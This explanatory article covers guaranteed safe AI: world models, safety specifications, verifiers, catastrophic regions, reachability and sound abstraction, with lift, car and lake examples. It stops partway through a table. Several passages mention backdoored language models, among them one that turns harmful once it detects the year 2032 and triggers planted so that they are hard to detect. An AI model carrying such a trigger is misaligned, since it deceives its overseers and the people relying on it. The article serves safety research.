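# Formal World Models and Safety Specifications for AI: Bounding a System and Identifying Where Its Behaviour Becomes Catastrophic

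## What a model-based safety guarantee is

A model-based safety guarantee is a limit on how likely a system is to cause a specified kind of harm, derived from a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Chip makers and aircraft builders have used guarantees of this general kind for decades. Over about the past ten years, some researchers have argued that AI systems should have them too, so that trust in a powerful AI would depend more on a proof that others can check and less on its record of good behaviour. General-purpose AI agents do not have such guarantees today. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's plan as a whole.

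### A lift with four states

A lift must never move with its doors open. To prove that it won't, an engineer first decides what to track, starting with whether the doors are open or shut and whether the car is moving or still. Together, these two facts make up the *state*, which is the model's full description of the lift at one moment, so this lift has four states. An *action* is a command the controller can give: open, close, start, stop or wait. The *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing actions. Here, the controller starts the car only when the doors are shut and opens the doors only when the car is still. The *model* specifies what follows from each action in each state.

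| State | Command | Next state | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doors open, car still | close | doors shut, car still | yes |
| doors open, car still | start | **doors open, car moving** | no |
| doors shut, car still | open | doors open, car still | yes |
| doors shut, car still | start | doors shut, car moving | yes |
| doors shut, car moving | stop | doors shut, car still | yes |
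| doors shut, car moving | open | **doors open, car moving** | no |

(Commands that change nothing, such as waiting, do not appear.) The *specification* is the precise statement of what is acceptable, in this case, that the lift never enters the state "doors open, car moving". The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) makes a version of this specification law. It requires an interlock that, in normal operation, keeps the car from starting unless all landing doors are shut and locked.

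The *proof* has two steps. First, the lift starts in a safe state, at rest with its doors open. Second, each of the four moves that the policy allows leads from a safe state to a safe state. The lift therefore stays safe however long it runs. Which permitted command comes next depends on the buttons that passengers press. The model lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof holds for all of them.

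### How a proof differs from a test

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a design meets a precise specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation. If the lift's designer forgot the rule that the lift may start only with its doors shut, the counterexample would be a single step in which the lift starts with its doors open. Some tools also attach a certificate to a yes, so that others can check the answer without repeating the search.

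A tester would instead run the lift and watch. The controller always has at least two permitted commands (waiting is one), so the lift could take more than 10³⁰ different courses in its first hundred steps. A tester could check only a tiny fraction of them, while the proof required checking four moves.

Edsger Dijkstra (1969) made this point about real hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming*. A circuit at his university multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He also saw that the problem is worse for large programs. If each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly pᴺ. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9 per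 cent likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's inner structure instead of treating it as a black box.

Systems sometimes fail fatally in cases that nobody tested. Harrison (2012), in *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel*, describes the Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991, when 28 soldiers died. Its software used a slightly inexact value for one tenth to compute the time since start-up. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud flies 500 metres. An hour-long trial would have shown an error a hundred times smaller, equivalent to about five metres of flight. Mathematics has similar examples. The count of primes stayed on one side of a well-known estimate for every number that anyone had tried, up to ten billion, yet Littlewood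 had proved in 1914 that the count crosses the estimate infinitely often.

Harrison also notes that verification is difficult, slow, and only as reliable as the models that go into it. A proof covers every case that the model allows, but none that the model omits.

### The three parts, and what happens without each

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors used the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that apply this scheme to AI. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce that guarantee. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.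 Each component can be weaker or stronger, and the guarantee may limit the probability of a violation when it can't rule one out.

The guarantee needs a world model as well as the other two parts because a proof about a program alone covers only the signals it sends. Suppose the lift's engineers had only the controller's program. They could still prove that it never sends "start" after the sensor reports open doors. But whether the car moves depends on the motor, the ropes and the brake, and a car can creep away from a landing without any command. The Lifts Working Group's *Directive 2014/33/EU and EU-type examination certificates for UCMP devices* (2015), a note from a European Commission body, confirms that devices against uncontrolled movement now count among a lift's safety components. The four-state table above also leaves out this kind of movement, because in it a car moves only on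 command. With an added row in which the brake slips while the doors are open, the proof fails until the designer adds a second device to catch the car. For an AI system, the gap between signals and effects is far wider. A proof that a program emits only certain kinds of text or code does not show what people and machines will then do with them.

Without a specification, the engineers could have a perfect simulator that predicts every journey and still have nothing to prove, because they would not know which journeys count as failures. Writing a specification takes thought even for lifts. A car has to line up with the floor, so the European Union directive permits it to move with its doors open inside specified zones near a landing, provided that the levelling speed is controlled. The rule "never move with the doors open" would forbid this legal and useful movement. The four-state model contains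 neither position nor speed, so the engineers would need a richer model to express the legal rule.

Suppose, finally, that the engineers have a model and a specification but no verifier. They can run simulations, which is still testing, or they can argue on paper. Paper arguments are wrong more often than one might expect. Harrison cites a 1985 article by Lamport and Melliar-Smith on keeping computer clocks in step when some of them are faulty. Its main theorem was true, but the central step of the proof was false, as were the first three of its five supporting lemmas. Errors like these are why the guarantee requires a certificate that a machine can check.

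### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand is formal methods, the branch of computer science that Dijkstra's notes helped to start. By about 2000, chip designers routinely used automatic provers. Intel had earlier done without them, and a mathematician working on number theory found an error in the division instruction of its early Pentium processors. The company set aside $475 million to cover the costs. Software developers adopted formal proof more slowly. The standard example of verified software is seL4, the core of a general-purpose operating system, which its developers proved correct against a formal specification.

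The habit of stating a tolerable probability of failure in advance comes from safety engineering. Aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, by convention rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear plant operators estimate the frequency of reactor core damage by tracing which combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies would cause it. These figures are calculated from models of how parts fail and are seldom logical proofs.

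AI researchers took up both strands in the mid-2010s. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early agenda for the field, included verification among its topics and suggested seL4 as a foundation for AI systems. It also proposed verifying the designs of the AI systems themselves, by assembling them from modules whose separate guarantees combine into one for the whole system. Seshia and colleagues were more worried, arguing that AI makes every input a verifier needs harder to provide. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to name all the variables that matter. If the modeller allows for any conceivable behaviour by other drivers as a precaution, the verifier reports so many imaginary collisions that its output is useless. The car's own software learns, so the system to be verified keeps changing. And nobody can define precisely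 what it is to recognise a pedestrian. Their good answer to this last difficulty was to write the specification for the whole car instead of the recogniser, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed the most ambitious version in *Provably safe systems*, which calls proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. They say that a 2013 paper by Omohundro and talks the two gave in 2018 and 2023 stated the idea earlier. They argue that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and that no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from an AI they do not trust and check it on simple hardware they do trust. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would run an order only if it came with a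 valid proof of its safety. Like Dijkstra, they want no black boxes. They expect neural networks to discover algorithms and proofs, and deployed systems to run ordinary code with its proofs attached.

The point about checking is strong, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that suitably built hardware would make a breach of the rules physically impossible, but this does not follow, because a theorem about hardware is a theorem about a model of the hardware. In 1978 some of Intel's memory chips began to make errors that no study of their logic would have predicted. Harrison traces the errors to alpha particles from the ceramic packaging, which was made in a factory on a river downstream from the waste of an old uranium mine. He adds that engineers keep such faults rare and well controlled. That is reassuring for a chip in ordinary use,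 but less so in the situation Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, where a capable adversary is looking for whatever the model left out.

The 2024 proposal is less strict than the earlier work because it allows probabilistic bounds and weaker verifiers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme on the same idea.

### The form of every guarantee

Harrison draws verification as a chain with four links: the actual requirements, the formal specification, the design model and the actual system. A proof joins the middle two. The outer connections, from what people want to what they wrote down and from the model to the physical thing, are not mathematical, and no theorem can supply them. Every guarantee of this kind therefore has the same conditional form:

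> **If** the world model covers reality, **and if** the specification captures the harm, **then** the probability of harm is at most *p*.

If the specification captures the harm, harm can't occur without violating the specification, so harm is no more likely than a violation. If the model covers reality, the real chance of a violation is no greater than the largest chance the model allows. The verifier has shown that this largest chance is at most *p*, so if both conditions hold, the real chance of harm is also at most *p*.

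Suppose, using invented figures, that the lift's brake lets the car slip on at most one stop in ten million, and that the second device fails to catch the car at most once in a thousand slips. The chance that the car moves with its doors open is then at most one in ten billion per stop. A lift that makes 1,000 stops a day for twenty years makes 7.3 million stops, which gives a *p* of about 0.0007 for its whole life. But if a flood in the shaft can disable the brake and the second device together, the one-in-a-thousand figure is wrong, and so is the total. If the engineers think there is a one in a hundred chance that their model omits something like this, they can claim only that the chance of harm is below about 0.011. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the model, which a tighter proof would not reduce.

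Each "if" needs to be examined separately, and the second is no easier than the first. Some harms are simple to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro give the rule that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, and contrast it with "don't drive humanity extinct", which they leave for later. Having AI write the specifications does not yet remove the difficulty. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for AI agents. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language, and between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning, but the reviewers expect further studies to change most of the figures in their survey substantially.

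## What it means to bound a system, and what a catastrophic region is

A *bound* is a limit that a quantity or behaviour provably does not exceed, given stated assumptions. The *p* in the conditional above is a bound on the probability of harm. To calculate it, an engineer needs to know which states count as harm and which states lead to harm whatever anyone does. A system in the second kind of state has already failed, even if the harm has not yet occurred.

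### A car that has not crashed yet

A car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), on a road too narrow for it to turn. Full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. Real brakes vary, but suppose for now that these don't. A car with speed *v* and braking *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 400/16 = 25 metres.

At 20 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and touching nothing. But even under full braking, it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at about 9 metres per second, and any other command makes the impact harder. The last chance to prevent the crash came when the car was 25 metres away.

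If the controller takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres at full speed before braking, and the boundary moves out to 35 metres. The boundary therefore depends on how quickly the controller can act as well as on the wall and the brakes. The model's state must also record whether the brakes are already on, because at 30 metres the car will stop in time if they are and will crash if the controller has yet to react.

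Roboticists call the car's situation at 20 metres an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama introduced the term in *Inevitable collision states* (2004) for any state from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle points out in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his motion planning textbook, that these states barely extend beyond the obstacle at low speeds but spread with the square of the speed. The region they form can also have a very different shape from the obstacle. If a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors, it may be unable to avoid a crash. If so, every state inside the cave belongs to the region, and so does every state outside from which the plane can't avoid entering.

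### Four sets of states

The example contains four sets that are easy to confuse.

| Set | Definition | The car at 20 m/s, with instant reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set | the states that count as the catastrophe itself | touching the wall while moving |
| Catastrophic region | the states from which no available course of action avoids the unsafe set | less than 25 m from the wall |
| Safe set | all other states | 25 m or more from the wall |
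| Invariant set | any set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves | depends on how the controller brakes |

The catastrophic region includes the unsafe set, since a car that is hitting the wall can't avoid hitting it. With *U* for the unsafe set and *C* for the catastrophic region, the worst-case definition is:

> *C* = { *x* : for every policy, some course of events that the model allows from state *x* reaches *U* }

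The words "some course of events" matter when an action can have several outcomes in the model. A state is then safe only if a single policy avoids *U* under all of them. If each action has only one outcome, the definition reduces to Fraichard and Asama's. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) notes that finding one path that avoids *U* is then enough to show that a state is safe. Showing that a state is catastrophic requires showing that every path from it leads to *U*.

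Control theorists reached the same idea by asking which states a system can stay within. Aubin's viability theory, which he sets out in *The method of characteristics revisited*, starts from a set *K* of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of *K* is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays in *K*. If *K* is everything outside the unsafe set, its viability kernel is the safe set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the remaining states the "unviability kernel" and notes that every trajectory from them fails in finite time.

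A state is in the safe set if some policy would keep the system safe from there. To stay safe, the system must actually follow a policy that keeps it inside an invariant set with no unsafe states. At 30 metres the car is in the safe set, but if the driver does nothing, it leaves the set a quarter of a second later. If the car's controller brakes fully whenever the distance falls to *v*²/2*a*, the whole safe set becomes invariant. The three safe states of the lift in the previous section form an invariant set under the lift's policy, as the two steps of the proof there showed. The lift has no momentum in its four-state model, so its catastrophic region is no larger than its unsafe set.

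*Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) defines "invariant" more strictly. A set is *viable* if some permitted control keeps the system inside it, and *invariant* only if every permitted control does. The two definitions of "invariant" agree once the designer fixes the policy, because only one control is then left.

People decide where the unsafe set begins, and the mathematics works equally well for different choices. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses almost the same definition, but counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable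 rather than catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as its example of a catastrophe.

### Computing the region backwards

Few systems have a shortcut like the braking formula. The general method starts at the unsafe set and works backwards in time. In the borderline case for the car, it comes to rest just as it reaches the wall. Half a second earlier, under full braking, it was moving at 4 metres per second. Its average speed over that half-second was 2 metres per second, so it was then 1 metre from the wall. Repeating this step gives the rest of the boundary.

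| Time before stopping | Speed | Distance needed | Distance needed with a 0.5 s reaction delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s | 1 m | 3 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s | 4 m | 8 m |
| 1.5 s | 12 m/s | 9 m | 15 m |
| 2.0 s | 16 m/s | 16 m | 24 m |
| 2.5 s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 35 m |

A car that is closer to the wall than the distance for its speed is in the catastrophic region.

For a model with finitely many states, the catastrophic region can be found by marking the unsafe states, then repeatedly marking any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The marked states form the catastrophic region, and the unmarked states form the largest set outside *U* that a controller can make invariant. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) describes the same result for continuous motion, where the computation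 runs over increasingly long periods until the answer stops changing.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, survey the standard way to do this for continuous motion, which is to solve a differential equation. They treat the problem as a game. One player controls the system and tries to keep it out of the unsafe set, while the other represents wind, other vehicles or anything else outside the system's control, and tries to push it in. They let the second player respond at each instant to the first, so that the answer holds for the worst disturbance. They call the result the "effective" unsafe set, which contains the "actual" one. For two aircraft, the actual unsafe set might be all states in which they are within five miles of each other, and the effective set would add all the states from which one pilot cannot prevent this if the other flies as badly as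 possible.

The survey also distinguishes states that can lead to the unsafe set at *exactly* the end of a period from those that can lead there at *any* time during it. Safety analysis needs the larger set, called a backward reachable tube, because a crash three seconds into a ten-second period still counts even if the system has left the unsafe set by the end. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, joined the two traditions by computing the roboticists' collision states with the control theorists' method. In effect, they expand each obstacle in the state space to include every state from which hitting it is inevitable.

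Computing the region is difficult because the usual method lays a grid over the states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 points, while six variables give a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller parts. LaValle considers the region too complicated to compute in the kind of planning he covers, where planners check only for the obstacles themselves.

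The problem is easier in hindsight. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) looks for the moment in recorded traffic when a collision became unavoidable. For each instant, an optimiser searches for a path that would have avoided all the other vehicles, assuming they would still have moved as recorded. The collision became unavoidable after the last instant with such a path. A driver doesn't know where the other vehicles will go, so a worst-case calculation would usually have put the car in the catastrophic region earlier.

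### When outcomes have probabilities

If the model attaches probabilities to outcomes, "cannot avoid" becomes a matter of degree, and the engineer has to choose an accepted probability *p*:

> *C*ₚ = { *x* : the least probability of reaching *U* from state *x*, over all policies, is greater than *p* }

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) gives the matching definition of the safe set as the states where this least probability is at most the tolerance. A system that starts in this set can meet the tolerance if it acts well, but no policy can meet it from any other state.

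Suppose, again with invented figures, that the car's controller reacts within half a second 999 times in 1,000 and takes a full second otherwise. With the longer delay, the car needs 45 metres to stop. A crash is certain below 35 metres and impossible at 45 metres or more. In between, even the best policy crashes once in 1,000 times. Lowering the accepted risk *p* can enlarge the catastrophic region but never shrink it: an engineer who accepts a one per cent risk would put the boundary at 35 metres, while one who accepts only one in a million would put it at 45.

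The calculation again runs backwards from the end of the period. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0 at that point. One step earlier, unsafe states keep the value 1, and every other state takes the smallest average next-step value that any action can achieve. At the start of the period, each state's value is the lowest achievable probability of reaching the unsafe set. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state and the time, and no randomness. They also point out that the exact calculation is infeasible for continuous systems, because it would require solving a problem for each of infinitely many states, so practical methods compute a bound on the value instead.

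### Worst cases and time limits

A worst-case bound is attractive because it requires no probability estimates and covers an opponent who deliberately picks the worst moment. But it can easily become vacuous. Engineers often model random disturbances with a bell curve, which gives some probability to a disturbance of any size. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes that the set of states such a system *could* reach is then often trivial, because it excludes almost nothing. In that case, the catastrophic region may be the whole space.

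A similar problem arises when the model gives the environment too much freedom. Christiano assumed that some policies never lead to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader objected that if the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and only outcomes count, then for any catastrophe, some environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. The objection seems right, so either the model has to limit what the environment can do, or the judge has to consider the agent's decisions as well as the outcomes.

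Robots in crowds have the same problem in practice. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that among many people, so many states count as inevitable collisions that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They therefore accepted a certain probability of collision. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* still assumes the worst case but counts fewer states as unsafe. A robot that can't see everything around it can't guarantee that nothing will ever hit it, so the paper guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if something does.

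The time a bound covers matters just as much. Suppose a planner checks only whether the car can avoid the wall for the next second. At 20 metres it can, because after a second of full braking the car is still 4 metres away. But it is then moving at 12 metres per second, too fast to stop before the wall. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows that when other objects move, no fixed look-ahead is long enough in general, because the collision may lie arbitrarily far in the future. For a fixed wall, the planner only needs to look ahead for the time the car takes to stop, which here is 2.5 seconds.

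Fraichard then examined the collision-avoidance methods of several robots that had worked in museums, exhibitions and a railway station without noticeable collisions. Every method broke at least one of his conditions for safety, either by treating moving people as stationary or by looking only a limited time ahead. He conjectured that the robots hadn't hit anyone because people kept out of their way, which would make the lack of collisions weak evidence that the robots themselves were safe.

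A probabilistic bound weakens over time, as the lift's tiny risk per stop added up over twenty years. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that the chance of staying safe forever is zero unless the acceptable states contain an invariant set, a region the system never leaves once inside. If there is one, the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching it without harm. If disturbances have no maximum size and simply add to the motion, the chance is zero. A probabilistic bound without an invariant set therefore needs a stated period.

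A bound may also be relative. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan of the British programme mentioned earlier, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This makes sense for a power grid that might fail anyway, since the operator wants to know how much risk the AI adds. A relative bound guarantees less when doing nothing is itself very dangerous.

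### A system that can answer only yes or no

All the bounds so far limit outcomes in the world, but an engineer can instead limit the system's outputs. A system that can answer only yes or no has about the tightest output bound possible, at one bit per question.

Suppose such a system answers the question "Is the road ahead clear?" for a driver in fog. The car is moving at 20 metres per second and is 40 metres from the wall. The system wrongly answers yes, and the driver carries on. One second later, because of a single wrong bit, the car is 20 metres from the wall, inside the catastrophic region. In a parked car, the same wrong answer would do nothing. The output bound is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the harm.

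Conversely, if the moving car has an automatic brake that engages in time whatever the driver does, a wrong answer cannot cause the crash. The outcome bound for this kind of crash would still hold if the engineer replaced the yes-or-no system with one that writes essays.

An output bound also weakens as the system gives more answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, and 128 are enough to reveal a 128-bit encryption key to someone who knows how the answers encode it.

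Output bounds are still useful because they need no assumptions about roads or drivers and make outcome bounds easier to prove. For each question, the engineer has to check only whether the driver stays in the safe set after a yes and after a no. If the system writes free text, she can't list the cases. Even with two cases, she still needs a model of the driver, which is why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. Where neither a proof nor a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation is available, it also accepts an estimate of that limit that converges as the computation continues.

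### Catastrophic inputs

For a trained model, such as a language model, researchers often ask about inputs instead of states. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation for AI safety theory, imagines an AI engineering assistant that receives a description of a project and suggests an action. A *catastrophic input* is a description that would make the assistant behave catastrophically, for example by suggesting a step that creates a doomsday device.

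A catastrophic region is a set of states of the world, and whether a state belongs to it depends on what every possible policy could achieve from there. Catastrophic inputs are texts, images or other signals, and they are specific to one trained model. Better brakes would move the point at which a car can no longer stop without changing the model's catastrophic inputs, and retraining the model would do the reverse.

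*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The change is triggered by evidence of the date in the model's input, so a tester could trigger it years early with a convincing false date, and an input with no sign of the date might not trigger it even in 2032. If the model does suggest something terrible, whether harm follows depends on who acts on the suggestion, as it did with the driver in the fog.

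The two kinds of region also tend to differ in shape. In the braking example, nearby states have similar futures, so one short inequality describes the whole region. A region of neural network inputs may be more scattered. Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they suggested that such inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every ordinary input, much as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number on a line. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) accepts that such a classifier is possible but questions why training would produce one. That is a fair objection to the idea of countless scattered pockets, which Szegedy and colleagues offered only as a possible explanation. The objection is less reassuring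 when somebody has tampered with the model, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant a trigger that, for cryptographic reasons, is very hard to detect without knowing it.

The Alignment Research Center describes a case in which the catastrophic region is easy to define but it is hard to find an input in it. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input, read as a list of true and false values, satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of conditions, and each condition is met if at least one of up to three variables has the required value. A small example with five variables and three conditions has 20 solutions among its 32 possible inputs, which a person can find by hand. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always tell whether any of them is a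 solution. A tester could run the model for years without seeing a failure and still not know whether a catastrophic input exists.

Checking a single input is easy here, since it takes one run and a judgement of the result. Checking a single state of the world can be harder. In a simple system, a formula may give the whole region, but in a complicated system even one state is hard to classify, because someone has to rule out every possible way of avoiding catastrophe.

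Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input may produce harmless output a million times and harmful output once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations which look only for bad inputs miss these rare failures, and that such failures will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. The definition of a catastrophic input therefore also needs a probability threshold, like the *p* in *C*ₚ. An engineer doesn't need to find these inputs or estimate how often they cause failures if she can prove that no output takes the world out of the safe set.

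### Catastrophes without a sharp edge

A crash happens at a single moment, but many harms build up over years, and it is less obvious that these harms have a catastrophic region with a boundary.

The arithmetic of a braking car often applies to harms that build up slowly. Suppose a factory releases one tonne of a poison each year into a lake that never loses any, and the fish die out when the total reaches 100 tonnes. The owners can cut the yearly amount by at most 0.1 tonnes each year. The rate of release corresponds to the car's speed and the cuts to its braking, so the lake takes in another 1²/(2 × 0.1) = 5 tonnes after the cuts begin. The catastrophic region therefore starts at 95 tonnes. If the authorities need 20 years to agree on action, it starts at 75, when the fish may still look healthy. The model must include the running total in its state, because the current rate alone doesn't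 show how close the lake is to the limit.

Researchers have used viability kernels for problems of this kind. The epidemic study mentioned above applies them to an outbreak with limited intensive care capacity, where the authorities may have to act well before the wards fill up. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) also considers courses of events that stay within the limits for as long as possible. Staying within the limits for longer matters more when the catastrophe is slow. A car inside the region has about a second left, but a lake may have decades, during which someone could invent a way to clean the water. The region depends on which actions the model includes, and new actions can become available over decades.

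The safe region can also shrink. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second always keeps at least 30 metres from any wall. It is safe as long as its brakes can slow it by at least 6.7 metres per second every second. If the brakes wear below that, the car can be outside the safe region even though it is driving exactly as before. People who let software run a power grid for years, and forget how to run it by hand, may be in a similar position. A model with no variable for their skill would not show the change.

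Slow change can also end in a sudden jump. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses systems in which a parameter fluctuates near a critical threshold, and shows under what conditions the probability of a sudden, large transition closely matches the probability of extreme damage. Such a system has a real boundary, but the parameter crosses it at random, so the probabilistic definition suits this case better than the worst-case one.

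The hardest case is harm that really is gradual, as when every extra tonne of poison kills a few more fish. The engineer can still choose a limit and compute a region, but no fact about the lake makes 100 tonnes a better limit than 90, and the region changes with the choice. It is more informative to compute nested regions for several levels of damage and set a separate accepted probability for each. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an existing tool of this form, the societal risk curve, which specifies how often per year society will tolerate harmful events of each size.

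## What a world model must be like to support a guarantee

The 25-metre boundary in the braking example assumed brakes that always work equally well. Real brakes vary with wear, load and weather, and if the model is wrong about them, the proof doesn't apply to the real car. A guarantee therefore needs a particular relation between the model and the real system, which most of what engineers now call world models lack.

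### Several things called world models

A verifier can reason through a formal world model, such as the lift's table of moves. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. It need not predict everything else, and its predictions may be imprecise. A model of the braking car can leave out the scenery and give a range of stopping distances. But a model must make clear where its assumptions apply, so that people can audit them.

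In machine learning, "world model" usually means a neural network trained to predict what happens next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these networks into five overlapping families. One family generates images. Genie, for example, produces video of what would follow from a user's actions. The results are easy to inspect, but a video can look convincing even when its physics is wrong, and each video shows only one possible future.

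Networks in the style of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next state rather than the next pixels. This avoids modelling irrelevant detail, but nobody has labelled the numbers, so it is unclear which states mean "the car has hit the wall". MuZero, a game-playing system, keeps even less information because it predicts only what it needs to choose good moves. Wang and colleagues warn that a state can be sufficient for a task and still lack a fact that matters for safety.

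A language model has no separate part that predicts the world. Researchers speak of its world model when they can decode facts from the activity inside the network, such as the position of the pieces in a board game that the network has seen only as a list of moves. This shows that the network holds the information, but it doesn't give a verifier the necessary list of what may follow from each action.

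A conventional physics simulator is closer than a learned one to a world model in the formal sense, because its builders can write down the assumptions under which its equations hold. Wang and colleagues note that a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises from them.

### Accuracy and soundness

A model is accurate if its predictions are usually close to what happens. It is sound if it leaves out nothing that can happen, so that a verifier using it may raise false alarms but never declares an unsafe system safe.

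Suppose the car's real braking varies evenly between 5 and 8 m/s². The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average, 6.5, which puts the boundary at about 31 metres. But a driver who starts braking at 31 metres will hit the wall nearly half the time. A second model gives only the range, 5 to 8. This narrows the stopping distance only to between 25 and 40 metres, but a driver who starts braking at 40 metres will never hit the wall.

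Averages mislead even more when software uses the model to choose actions. A planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick those whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. Even if the model were right about 99.9 per cent of the robot's past journeys, the robot could still choose the shortcut because the model is wrong about it.

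### Sound abstraction

Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the set of states that can really follow when the controller gives command *u* in state *x*. The model has its own, simpler states, and *G*(*a*, *u*) is the set of states that it allows after command *u* in model state *a*. A function *α* links the two by assigning to each real state the model state that describes it. The model is a *sound abstraction* if, for every real state *x* and command *u*:

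> *α*(*x*′) ∈ *G*(*α*(*x*), *u*) for every *x*′ in *F*(*x*, *u*)

For every step the real system can take, the model must allow a matching step. *α*(*x*) must also be unsafe in the model whenever *x* is unsafe in the real system.

Safety in the model then carries over to reality. Suppose the real system passes through states *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, under a controller that chooses its commands based on the model states. By the condition, the model allows the step from *α*(*x*₀) to *α*(*x*₁), then the step to *α*(*x*₂), and so on. Every real course of events therefore has a counterpart in the model. If the verifier has shown that no course in the model reaches an unsafe state, no real course does either. The model may also allow courses that could never happen, and these cause the false alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea more generally, with probabilities and with several model states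 for one real state.

The four-state lift fails this test, because it has no step to match a brake that slips while the doors are open.

Simplifying a model often makes its outcomes less definite. Suppose a model of the car records distance only in whole metres, rounded down. A car between 27 and 28 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second and braking at exactly 8 m/s², travels 1.96 metres in the next tenth of a second. If it started at 27.0 metres, it is now at 25.04, but if it started at 27.99, it is at 26.03. The model must therefore list both 25 and 26 as possible next states, although the real motion involves no chance.

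No theorem can prove that the condition holds in reality. Engineers can prove that it holds relative to a more detailed model, such as the equations of mechanics, but they must rely on measurement to check how well that model matches reality.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if someone built it. The examples here apply their levels to the braking car.

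| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | a driving network trained on recorded journeys |
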